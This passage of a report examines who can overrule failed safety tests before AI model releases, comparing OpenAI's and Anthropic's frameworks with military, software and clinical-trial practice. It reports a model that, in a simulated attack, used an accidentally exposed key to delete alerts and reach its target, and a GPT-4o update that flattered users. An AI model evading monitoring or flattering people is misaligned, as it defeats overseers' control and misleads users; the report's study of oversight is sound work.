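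The crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to zero more than once, but each time they closed the pipe it rose again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that one crew member attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up was pressing on the fluid below. Experts the commission consulted dismissed the theory.

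BP's supervisors then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a second pipe into the well. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, but the gauge on the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. Since both pipes led to the same well, the readings should have matched, and the difference meant something was wrong with the well or the test. The crew and the supervisors accepted the kill line reading and declared the test a success. About two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

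The commission found that neither BP nor Transocean, the rig's owner, had a written procedure for interpreting the test, and that government rules did not require one. BP also either had no policy requiring staff to call engineers on shore when the data were confusing, or did not enforce one. The people who wanted to finish the job could therefore decide among themselves what counted as a pass.

An honesty score is a much less reliable indicator of danger than a pressure gauge, so xAI had more reason than the crew to doubt that its bad result meant danger. But both had a theory for why the result was harmless, and both went ahead without testing it.

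### How to recognise a reinterpretation

The date an explanation first appeared is the easiest thing to check. xAI's framework had no exemption for coding models until the company needed one. OpenAI explained its condition about autonomy on the day it released the model for which that condition mattered. A late explanation can still be true, because nobody foresees every fault in a test. It should therefore come with a prediction that someone can check before the launch. A test of honesty on coding tasks would have shown whether xAI was right that the dishonesty would not carry over to coding.

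Reviewers also need to check both for harmless answers marked as dangerous and for dangerous answers marked as harmless. In the invented example, they reread only the 42 successful attacks and reclassified 22 as harmless, a process that could only lower the count. If graders sometimes mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one, they probably make the opposite mistake too, and some of the 1,958 attacks marked as blocked may have worked. A fair review would include a random sample of those, and the reviewers would not know how the first graders had marked each attack.

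OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes a reinterpreted result that readers can judge for themselves. In one simulated attack, the model set off so many alarms that the exercise locked it out. It then found a key that the designers had accidentally left exposed, used it to delete the alerts and reached its target. OpenAI fixed the mistake and reran the exercise. The model failed this time, and the results table records a failure. Finding an unplanned way in is arguably what a good attacker does, so the first run could count as a success. The card describes both runs, so a reader who takes that view can change the score. The correction didn't affect the decision, because OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

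Another warning sign is when the people who want to launch decide what the rule covers. On the rig, the people who ran the test and explained the result were also waiting to move on to the next step. It is harder to tell whether this happened at the AI companies. xAI's card doesn't name anyone who decided that the result was no concern, and Google answered through a spokesperson. OpenAI did name its Safety Advisory Group, but that is an internal panel. People inside these companies can feel strong pressure to find that a threshold was not crossed, as Holden Karnofsky has said of Anthropic's old policy. It therefore helps if the person who decides what the rule covers has no stake in the launch date.

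Disputes over wording are harder to prevent, because no rule covers every case. A company can name someone to interpret its framework and publish each ruling when the question first comes up, which is usually well before a launch. If a question is still open on release day, the safest default is to apply the stricter reading until someone settles it. Courts similarly read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Applying the stricter reading will sometimes delay a harmless product, but it gives the company a reason to write clearly. If the delay seems unacceptable, someone with the authority can still sign a waiver.

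## Name who can overrule the gate at an AI company

AI companies' frameworks differ on who must sign a waiver. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make it together. The companies differ more in who can stop the chief executive and when those people learn of the decision.

| | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who is only told |
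|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Employees who ask for a summary |
| Anthropic, usual case | Company experts | Internal reviewers and usually outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy names nobody | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
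| Anthropic, when comparison with rivals plays a major role | Company experts | Internal reviewers and usually outside experts | The same two, with the approval of the board and the Trust | The policy names nobody | At least 200 employees, who receive the full risk report |

### OpenAI's advisers have no veto

OpenAI's staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. If the model has reached the High danger level, the group also judges its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

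OpenAI's advisory group can't block a launch by withholding its advice. Leadership may decide without that advice, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. OpenAI says this is meant to combine fresh perspectives with experience, but short terms also let a chief executive replace a persistent objector within a year.

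The group does have the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This power is useful because ruling that a gate does not apply is one of the less noticeable ways to bypass it. But the framework doesn't make clear whether leadership's right to act without the group also extends to this decision.

Under the framework, a model at the High level also "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but leadership can reject its answer. A chief executive could therefore release a model against the group's advice without waiving the rule, by concluding that the safeguards were sufficient.

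In its legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. The document has no procedure for accepting a risk that the company has judged unacceptable, and it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides.

In the invented example, a safeguard let through 2.1% of attacks when the limit was 1%. At OpenAI, the advisory group would presumably find that safeguard inadequate. The chief executive could then delay the launch, limit it or overrule the group. To overrule the group and stay within the framework, the chief executive would have to judge that 2.1% was safe enough. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, so some trace of the disagreement should exist inside the company, but nobody would have signed anything called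 a waiver.

The board can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports from leadership. But OpenAI does not need the board's approval before a release, and the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee that leadership has overruled the group, so the board could end up reviewing a launch that has already happened. OpenAI can still switch off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or undo an attack that someone has carried out using a model.

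Leadership controls changes to the *Preparedness Framework* as well. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual process. So the person who can overrule a gate can also rewrite it without the group's consent. More people take part in changing the compliance document. Several officers may propose updates, the legal department runs the process, and important changes go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight.

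### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, moved to a narrower job on AI self-improvement.

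The *Preparedness Framework* makes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has become critically dangerous, and leadership responsible for the final decision. Reorganising the testers doesn't change either role. TNW overstates the testing team's old role when it argues that a named team used to make this judgement and that people OpenAI has not named now make it.

OpenAI has not announced any change to those rights. In May 2026, when it published its compliance document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach. In August, it promised to "evolve" the framework, but the changes it described concerned monitoring, training and security. The advisory group also appears to still exist. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe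 on its own* to the group, the board's safety committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They told all three that "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

The reorganisation could still affect decisions, because a group that only advises depends on the people who write its reports. A single team can notice that a model's moderate skills in two areas add up to a serious danger, which separate specialists may miss. But, as TNW acknowledges, a central team's warnings may be ignored, and specialists who work beside the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. The reporting line to the head of safety gives some protection against pressure from product managers. The amount of protection depends on whom the head of safety answers to, and TNW reports that OpenAI had folded its safety work back into research in July.

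Outsiders still can't tell who made OpenAI's most serious decision under the framework so far. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, it wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient for release. The announcement doesn't name a decision-maker or give the advisory group's recommendation. The framework implies that the chief executive or a delegate had the final say, but it doesn't show which of them decided or whether the group agreed.

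OpenAI has been more specific about who should stop a training run or a test that is going wrong. It described a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, when there is doubt before a release, the chief executive decides what to do.

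In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was working on a framework for this, which may add a new gate. The company will have to decide who can let a run continue when the documentation falls short.

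### Anthropic requires two executives

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment of its models' risks is adequate and whether any resulting plans to develop or deploy a model go ahead. Company experts first assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues and usually outside experts criticise. The chief executive and the officer then receive both the report and the criticism.

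The policy doesn't state what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, especially as the officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions. That would give the officer a veto. But the officer is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't state who appoints or can dismiss them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer may have to risk their job to use the veto.

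The officer also interprets the policy, so staff at least know whom to ask when a rule is unclear. That would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's wording. The drawback is that the officer can decide what a gate requires and then help decide whether to release the model.

After approving a report, the two executives must promptly share it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Normally neither has to approve anything, but both must approve the risk report if marginal risk (the risk a product adds beyond what rivals' products already impose) "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead.

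This puts the extra check where a company most needs one, because almost any developer can argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. But the policy doesn't state who judges whether that comparison played a major role. In practice, the executives whose decision would need approval if it did will be the first to judge.

The policy also doesn't make clear whether a launch that falls between two risk reports has to wait for the board and the Trust. They approve the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, not with each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the approval rule mentions only the risk report.

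Suppose that Anthropic's executives faced the invented 2.1% result. They could decide that the successful attacks did little harm, release the model with two signatures and inform the board. If they argued instead that a rival's model was even easier to attack, they would also need the board and the Trust to approve. Executives in a hurry would therefore have a reason to give the first justification, even if the second had persuaded them.

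The Trust has gained some power to investigate. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also receives regular briefings. These powers help the Trust discover a bad decision but don't let it stop a release.

Anthropic's executives have less control over the rules than OpenAI's do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, including its gates, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. The two executives usually don't need the board's consent to go ahead despite a bad result.

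Some departures from a policy are too small for anyone to take to the chief executive. In October 2024, Anthropic voluntarily published a list of ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and it left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable, but its account doesn't name anyone who approved them. A testing team can easily settle such matters alone, so a company should also name who may accept a late or incomplete test.

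### Other companies

Executives also made the final decision under several frameworks that other developers published in 2025. Microsoft gave it to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. At Amazon, senior leadership reviewed the safeguard tests and made a "go/no-go" decision. Meta left approval to a leadership team, which could also ask for more tests or stronger protections. Google DeepMind required an appropriate company governance body to find the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) xAI did not name anyone to weigh a release's benefits against a bad test result.

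Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on one should check the current text and whether it identifies a particular person. "Senior leadership" might mean one executive or ten, and if it means ten, each can later say that someone else made the decision.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had disputes over who could bypass a safety review before it adopted its current framework. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before either company released them.

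Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved the test later.

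A board that reviews a test after it has begun can still stop the test from spreading, but people have already used the model. The case also shows a weakness of a gate that two companies share. Microsoft controlled Bing, so it could start a test there whether or not the joint board had met.

The second dispute concerned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the testimony that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that this was incorrect. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth when he said it, she answered "no".

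Murati gave this evidence under oath and had worked closely with Altman, but she now runs a competing AI company, as does Musk. Harrison Dupré reports no reply from Altman on this point, so the article gives only one side. Even if Murati's account is accurate, Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, although she plainly didn't think so.

Whatever Altman believed, the arrangement was fragile if the chief technology officer could hear of an exemption by word of mouth from the person with the most authority over the launch. A company can easily avoid this. Whoever can grant an exemption should send it in writing to the people who run the gate, and they should treat the review as mandatory until it arrives. This would reveal an honest misunderstanding as quickly as a false claim.

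### One accountable person or a veto

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called on OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The change would turn the group's advice into a veto, and OpenAI has some good reasons to resist it.

When one person decides, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. A committee can spread blame so widely that nobody feels responsible, and a member who blocks a launch doesn't have to answer for the customers who go without a security fix. One person can also act faster in an emergency. Advisers may speak more freely if their advice isn't binding, because colleagues who want to launch have less reason to pressure them.

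The chief executive is usually also the person who would suffer most from a delay. Investors and customers complain about a late product at once, while the harm from a dangerous one may come much later and fall mostly on strangers. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate chooses the advisers, decides whether to follow their advice, and can change the framework. Only the board has the formal power to correct a bad decision.

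OpenAI's board has found it hard to use its strongest power, which is dismissing the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but he returned within days after staff protested and Microsoft intervened. Directors who remember this might hesitate to reverse a launch that staff and investors want. The episode doesn't prove that they would fail to do it, though, because reversing one launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive.

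For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on how they may use the model. That recommendation is about misuse, not release decisions. Still, if a chief executive cannot be trusted to use such a model without controls, it is odd to let the chief executive and one member of staff decide whether it is safe to release.

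A veto has its own weaknesses. The people who hold it may never use it if the chief executive can dismiss them, and they can't use it if they first hear of a decision after the launch. They may also mistakenly hold back a model that would have helped defenders find security flaws.

A company can require a second signature and still have a single accountable decider, as NASA does with its waivers. An AI company could do the same for failed gates only. The chief executive would decide alone whether to release a model that passed. To release one that failed, the chief executive would need a safety officer or board committee to agree before signing the risk acceptance.

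This second signatory should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss alone, and should get the test results directly from the testers. The signatory should also have a deadline to answer, so that nobody can block a launch by not replying. If the signatory refuses or misses the deadline, the chief executive could take the matter to the full board, and the model would stay unreleased until the board had voted.

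With the invented launch six days away, the second signatory might have two days to answer and the board two more to hear an appeal. That would leave two days to prepare the launch if the board agreed. Two days would be too short to build a better safeguard, so the board would have to choose between a delay and a release at 2.1%, and its members would have to sign the decision.

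## Match the approver to the size of the risk

Defence and software organisations grade failures so that a middle manager can accept a small risk, but only a senior official can accept a large one. If a late test needed the same signatures as a broken safeguard against weapons, either the release would be delayed for no good reason or the signatories would get used to signing without reading.

### The US military's risk matrix

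Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate every hazard in a weapon or vehicle by how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. (The current version, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended edition.)

The standard has four severity categories. A Catastrophic accident could kill someone, cause a permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that make someone miss at least a day of work and losses of at least $100,000, and Negligible covers anything smaller. Each category also has its own level of environmental damage.

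Probability runs from Frequent, for an accident likely to happen often in the life of one item, down to Improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. Engineers may use a sixth level, Eliminated, only when the hazard no longer exists, and no amount of training or protective equipment can earn that rating. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
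|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

According to a policy briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the program manager accepts Low and Medium risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks. The component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole service, accepts High risks. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007), that executive was an assistant secretary of the Navy.

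Suppose the battery of a new drone could catch fire while a soldier is charging it. The fire could kill the soldier, so the severity is Catastrophic, however rarely it happens. Engineers think a fire is unlikely but possible during a drone's life, so the probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. A program executive officer must sign before any soldier charges one. If a redesigned battery brought the chance of a fire below one in a million, the risk would fall to Medium and the program manager could sign. The standard advises against relying only on warning labels and training when an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical.

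For Serious and High risks, the official also needs formal agreement from a user representative. This is a command or agency that represents the people who will use the equipment or, in a test, is responsible for the people exposed to the hazard. The representative must be at the same level as the official, so the official can't order it to agree.

The probability estimate can decide who signs, and it is often the least certain part of the risk assessment. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one drone in a million will have a fatal fire, the military would need about three million drones to serve out their lives without one, so engineers have to rely on analysis and tests of parts. A slightly more optimistic estimate can turn a Serious risk into a Medium one, which the program manager, who is also accountable for the schedule, can accept.

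The U.S. Air Force (2014) let its program offices add numbers to the matrix's probability levels but not change its severity categories. An office therefore couldn't lower a risk's rating by classifying a death as merely Critical, though it could still do so by estimating the probability too optimistically.

The matrix also rates hazards one at a time. If a drone has ten hazards, each with a 0.9 in a million chance of killing someone, each is a Medium risk that the program manager can accept. A single hazard with the combined chance of about nine in a million would be Serious.

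### One official for the whole system

US federal rules for computer systems address this problem by making one person responsible for all of a system's risks together. Under the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that person is a senior manager called the authorizing official. The official reads an assessment of the system's security and privacy protections and a plan for fixing the weaknesses, then either accepts the remaining risk or refuses to let the system run. Staff can prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate it.

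NIST expects the official to be senior enough to understand and accept the risk. This official often controls the system's budget or runs the operation that depends on it, and so knows the consequences of a delay but also has a strong reason to want the system running. It is therefore useful to add a user representative, as the military does, who gives the people who would be harmed a voice of equal rank in the decision.

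### Microsoft's final review

In Microsoft's older process, a decision went to senior executives when the product team and its security adviser could not agree. *Phase 5*, the company's 2012 guide to the last stage of its Security Development Lifecycle, describes a final review with three outcomes. A product passes if the team has fixed every problem the review found. It passes with exceptions if the team and the adviser agree on a compromise for the remaining problems, which the team must then fix in the next release. If they cannot agree, the adviser cannot approve the product and the team cannot release it. The team must then either fix what it can or escalate the dispute to senior executives.

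For an escalation, the adviser and the team write a joint report on the risk and the reason for going ahead. It usually goes to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company. This pairing is sensible because one answers for the product and the other for its safety, but the guide doesn't specify who prevails if they disagree.

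Microsoft treated attempts to avoid the review more severely than honest requests for an exception. If a team falsely claimed that it was exempt or had passed, it failed immediately and the matter always went to executives. This is a good rule for any release gate, because evasion is less visible than an honest request and should go to more senior people. However, teams had to complete the security review before the final release but not before a public test version, so people outside the company could use the product before it was reviewed.

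The guide advised teams to start reviewing four to six weeks before release, so they had time to fix any serious problems the review found.

If only disagreements are escalated, an adviser who is tired of arguing, or who underestimates a problem, can agree to a serious risk without any executive hearing of it. Microsoft's current process is closer to the military's. Under its *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, the severity of the risk determines which level of management must review an exception, even if everyone agrees, and each exception expires.

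### Google's error budgets

Google's engineers need no signature for small failures, but they limit how many a service may have. They set a reliability target for the service, such as 99.9%, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for about 43 of them, as a Google speaker explained in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. The budget exists because perfect reliability would cost far more than it is worth to users.

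Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, applies this to an imaginary game that receives a million requests in four weeks and may fail to answer 1,000 of them, which is its error budget. While the game stays within that budget, developers can release new versions every day. If failures over the past four weeks exceed it, the team halts all releases until the four-week total falls back within the budget. The policy also requires an investigation and at least one top-priority repair whenever a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, so a bad release that caused 250 failures would require both.

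The freeze exempts only security fixes and fixes for bugs so urgent that engineers drop everything else. The policy doesn't let anyone waive it for an important launch. If people disagree about how to calculate the budget or what it requires, the chief technology officer decides. The officer could in practice end a freeze by ruling that some failures don't count, but everyone knows in advance who will make that ruling.

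Some teams escalate in stages. Google Cloud describes a policy in which automatic alerts go first to the reliability engineers, who call in the developers if they need help. The engineers block releases once the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort and suggests that teams first agree to spend more of their time on reliability.

An error budget counts every failure towards the same total, so small risks that nobody would otherwise add up are counted together. But it lets some harm happen before anyone reacts, which is reasonable for failed requests in a game. An AI company could use an error budget for frequent, minor failures, such as wrongly refusing harmless questions, but it couldn't accept a few successful attacks with a biological weapon.

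### Breaking the glass

Sometimes there is no time to find an approver. If a payment system fails at three in the morning and an automated check is blocking the repair, an engineer may need to skip the check. Software teams call this "breaking the glass", after the pane over a fire alarm. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, for example, blocks software that lacks the required approvals. If an engineer marks a deployment as an emergency, the software runs anyway and the system records the event in an audit log.

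Letting a fairly junior engineer overrule a gate can be safe if the engineer can quickly undo the change and someone senior reads the log soon afterwards, even though it seems to contradict the principle that bigger risks need more senior approvers. The automatic log matters because an engineer dealing with an emergency may forget to write anything down, and one who wants to hide a bypass would choose not to.

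Frequent use of the bypass suggests that the normal process is too slow. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a Google Cloud research team that studies software delivery, advises companies to make the regular process fast enough for emergencies too.

Emergency changes are not always more dangerous than others. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, reviewed technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that 1.5% of emergency changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major ones. The FCA suggested that firms may take more care in an emergency. The figures don't show that skipping a check is safe, because emergency repairs may be smaller than planned upgrades and firms can still have someone approve them.

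### More signatures may not help

Adding a more senior approver may not make releases safer. The best-known research on software releases, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked with software and found no evidence that formal approval was linked to a lower share of failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

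Approval might make things worse because, when each release needs a slow approval, developers save up their changes and release many at once. A large batch has more places for something to go wrong, and the fault is harder to find afterwards. The survey data supported this explanation. In the same survey, respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

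The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because two of the four measures the researchers used to group respondents are about speed (how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users). Waiting for a board worsens both almost by definition. The finding about failed changes avoids that problem, but a survey taken at one moment can't show what caused what. Organisations often add approvals after a run of bad releases, as DORA acknowledges, so the failures may have come first. The researchers also recruited respondents through email lists, social media and referrals, which probably favoured organisations already familiar with the methods DORA recommends.

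The FCA's review also raised doubts about approval boards. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), boards approved more than 90% of the major changes in the review, and some firms' boards had not rejected any. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the FCA suggested the boards may work more like "flight control" than a quality check.

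However, even an excellent board should approve most major changes, because about 96% of them caused no incident. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a board is useless. The board's value depends on whether it stops the dangerous changes and whether teams prepare better because they expect questions. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made changes more successfully, so its review is hardly an argument against oversight in general.

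Both sets of findings are mostly about routine changes, whereas a waiver follows a failed test, which gives the approver a particular reason to expect trouble. DORA recommends that colleagues review ordinary changes, that automated checks pick out risky ones for closer scrutiny, and that senior boards handle decisions such as whether to accept more business risk to release sooner. This is compatible with graded waivers, but it counts against sending every AI update to a board, which would soon approve nearly all of them out of habit.

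### Grading AI releases

An AI company could copy the military's matrix but would have trouble filling in the probability. In the invented example, 2.1% of attacks get past the safeguard, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how many people attack the model, what they want and whether they can carry out the rest of their plan. No company can estimate all of that well, and executives who want to launch would be tempted to choose a low number.

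Department of Defense engineers have a similar difficulty with software, so they instead combine the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has, from fully autonomous down to no effect on safety. The result determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. If they leave the work for the most critical software unfinished, they must record the risk as High. AI companies could adopt the same rule. A missing or incomplete safeguard test would then need a signature from someone more senior, and nobody could lower the risk level by skipping the test.

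The severity scale would also need higher levels. One death or a loss of $10 million already counts as Catastrophic in the military's matrix, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. On the military's scale, a model that could contribute to one death would need the same signature as one that could contribute to thousands.

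The user representative's role is harder for an AI company to copy. A military command can speak for the soldiers who will recharge the drone, but most of the people a dangerous AI model might hurt don't use it, and no one inside the company represents them. An outside trustee or a government body could take the role, though neither would know as much about daily use as a military command does.

Software practices such as error budgets and emergency bypasses depend heavily on rollback, or returning to the previous version. A company that runs a model on its own computers can roll back within minutes. It could let an engineer on night duty skip a check to tighten a safeguard or restore an earlier one, as long as the system logs the skipped check. No one should use this bypass to loosen a safeguard or release a model that has failed its test.

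*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a release system that requires, among other conditions, a working rollback before a model goes live. Independent safety and security approvers must both sign, and the model stays offline if any condition is unmet. The system is a design and is not in use. It has no graded override, so a company that wanted to release a failed model would have to issue new limits and have the approvers sign them. Whoever sets the limits would then have the power to overrule a failed test.

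A model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public can't meet the rollback condition, because the company can't recall the copies. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. If the company in the invented example published its model's weights, the 2.1% would be a poor measure of the risk, and the company would have to judge what the model can do without safeguards. A chief executive and a second signatory might reasonably decide whether to approve a hosted release that they can withdraw the next day. Publishing the weights of a model that has crossed a capability threshold should need the full board's approval, even if the safeguard passed its test.

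## Hear the objections before deciding

Even the most senior approver relies on other people to point out what is wrong with a release. In a clinical trial, for example, a data monitoring committee sees the results while the trial is running and advises the company, which decides what to do without seeing them.

### Advisers who know more than the decider

A trial's sponsor, or the steering committee of researchers that runs the trial, usually appoints the monitoring committee. Its members are mostly doctors and statisticians who have no financial stake in the drug and no other role in the trial. A statistician from outside the sponsor's team prepares a report comparing the treatment groups, and the committee discusses it in private. The sponsor's staff may join a separate session on matters such as recruitment.

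Sponsors stay out of the private session because the results could influence how they run the trial. If a sponsor learned halfway through that its drug did nothing for heart attacks but seemed to reduce strokes, it might make strokes the main outcome. Doctors who heard that one group was doing better might stop enrolling patients. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can also change the trial for a good reason without anyone suspecting that the results prompted the change.

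The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor or steering committee decides. When the committee recommends continuing, it usually gives no reasons, since they would reveal the results. If it recommends stopping, it has to share some of the data, because nobody can sensibly decide without it. The sponsor may reject the advice, though regulators and ethics boards can then ask why.

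### The split over doxazosin

Sometimes the advisers disagree among themselves. ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure drugs in high-risk patients aged 55 and over, compared chlorthalidone, an old diuretic, with three other drugs, including doxazosin, an alpha blocker. The main question was which drug best prevented heart attacks and deaths from coronary heart disease.

By early 2000 doxazosin was doing about as well as chlorthalidone on that question, and about as many patients had died in each group. But the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the US agency that sponsored the trial, reported in an alert to doctors that patients on doxazosin had 25% more cardiovascular events of all kinds and were twice as likely to go into hospital with heart failure. Over four years, 8.13% of the doxazosin group developed heart failure, against 4.45% of the chlorthalidone group, or about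 37 extra cases for every 1,000 patients.

A stopping boundary for the main outcome could not settle whether to continue, and the monitoring board split when it voted. One argument for continuing was that heart failure was a secondary outcome, and doctors need more judgement to diagnose it than to record a death. Another was that chlorthalidone is a diuretic, which removes fluid, so it might have been hiding early heart failure as well as preventing it. The argument for stopping was that the trial was very unlikely to find a difference in the main outcome by its planned end, so patients would have continued to face the extra risk for little new knowledge. About a million Americans were also taking an alpha blocker for high blood pressure.

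A specially formed committee then reviewed the evidence and recommended stopping the doxazosin arm. The institute ended that arm and continued the rest of the trial. Convening a second committee is a good way to handle a split, because the decider gets a fresh reading of the data and doesn't have to side with whichever faction is more convenient. The second committee needs a short deadline, since patients stay on the suspect drug while it meets.

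### The testers who thought GPT-4o was slightly off

OpenAI had a much vaguer warning in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new version before launch, thought it "felt" slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back based on these impressions alone. The company launched it because of the good response from users.

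The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call".

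OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is easy to judge too harshly. No tester had explicitly named sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI's account doesn't include how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers are uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If testers object to every second update and most of those updates turn out fine, overruling them will usually be right.

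OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against two favourable results, from an A/B test and from automated tests, that could hardly have detected sycophancy. People often like flattery, so a test of what users like will tend to favour a flattering model. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in training the update, and it believes this helped to make the model too agreeable. An A/B test that counted the same ratings would then reward what the training had taught. The automated tests didn't measure sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI could have asked the testers to collect the answers that bothered them, then spent a day or two testing for whatever those answers had in common.

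The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers. The launch process made this likely because only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI ran tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track its progress. By this report's definitions, the company overrode its advisers but waived no hard gate, because the model had passed every evaluation that could block its launch.

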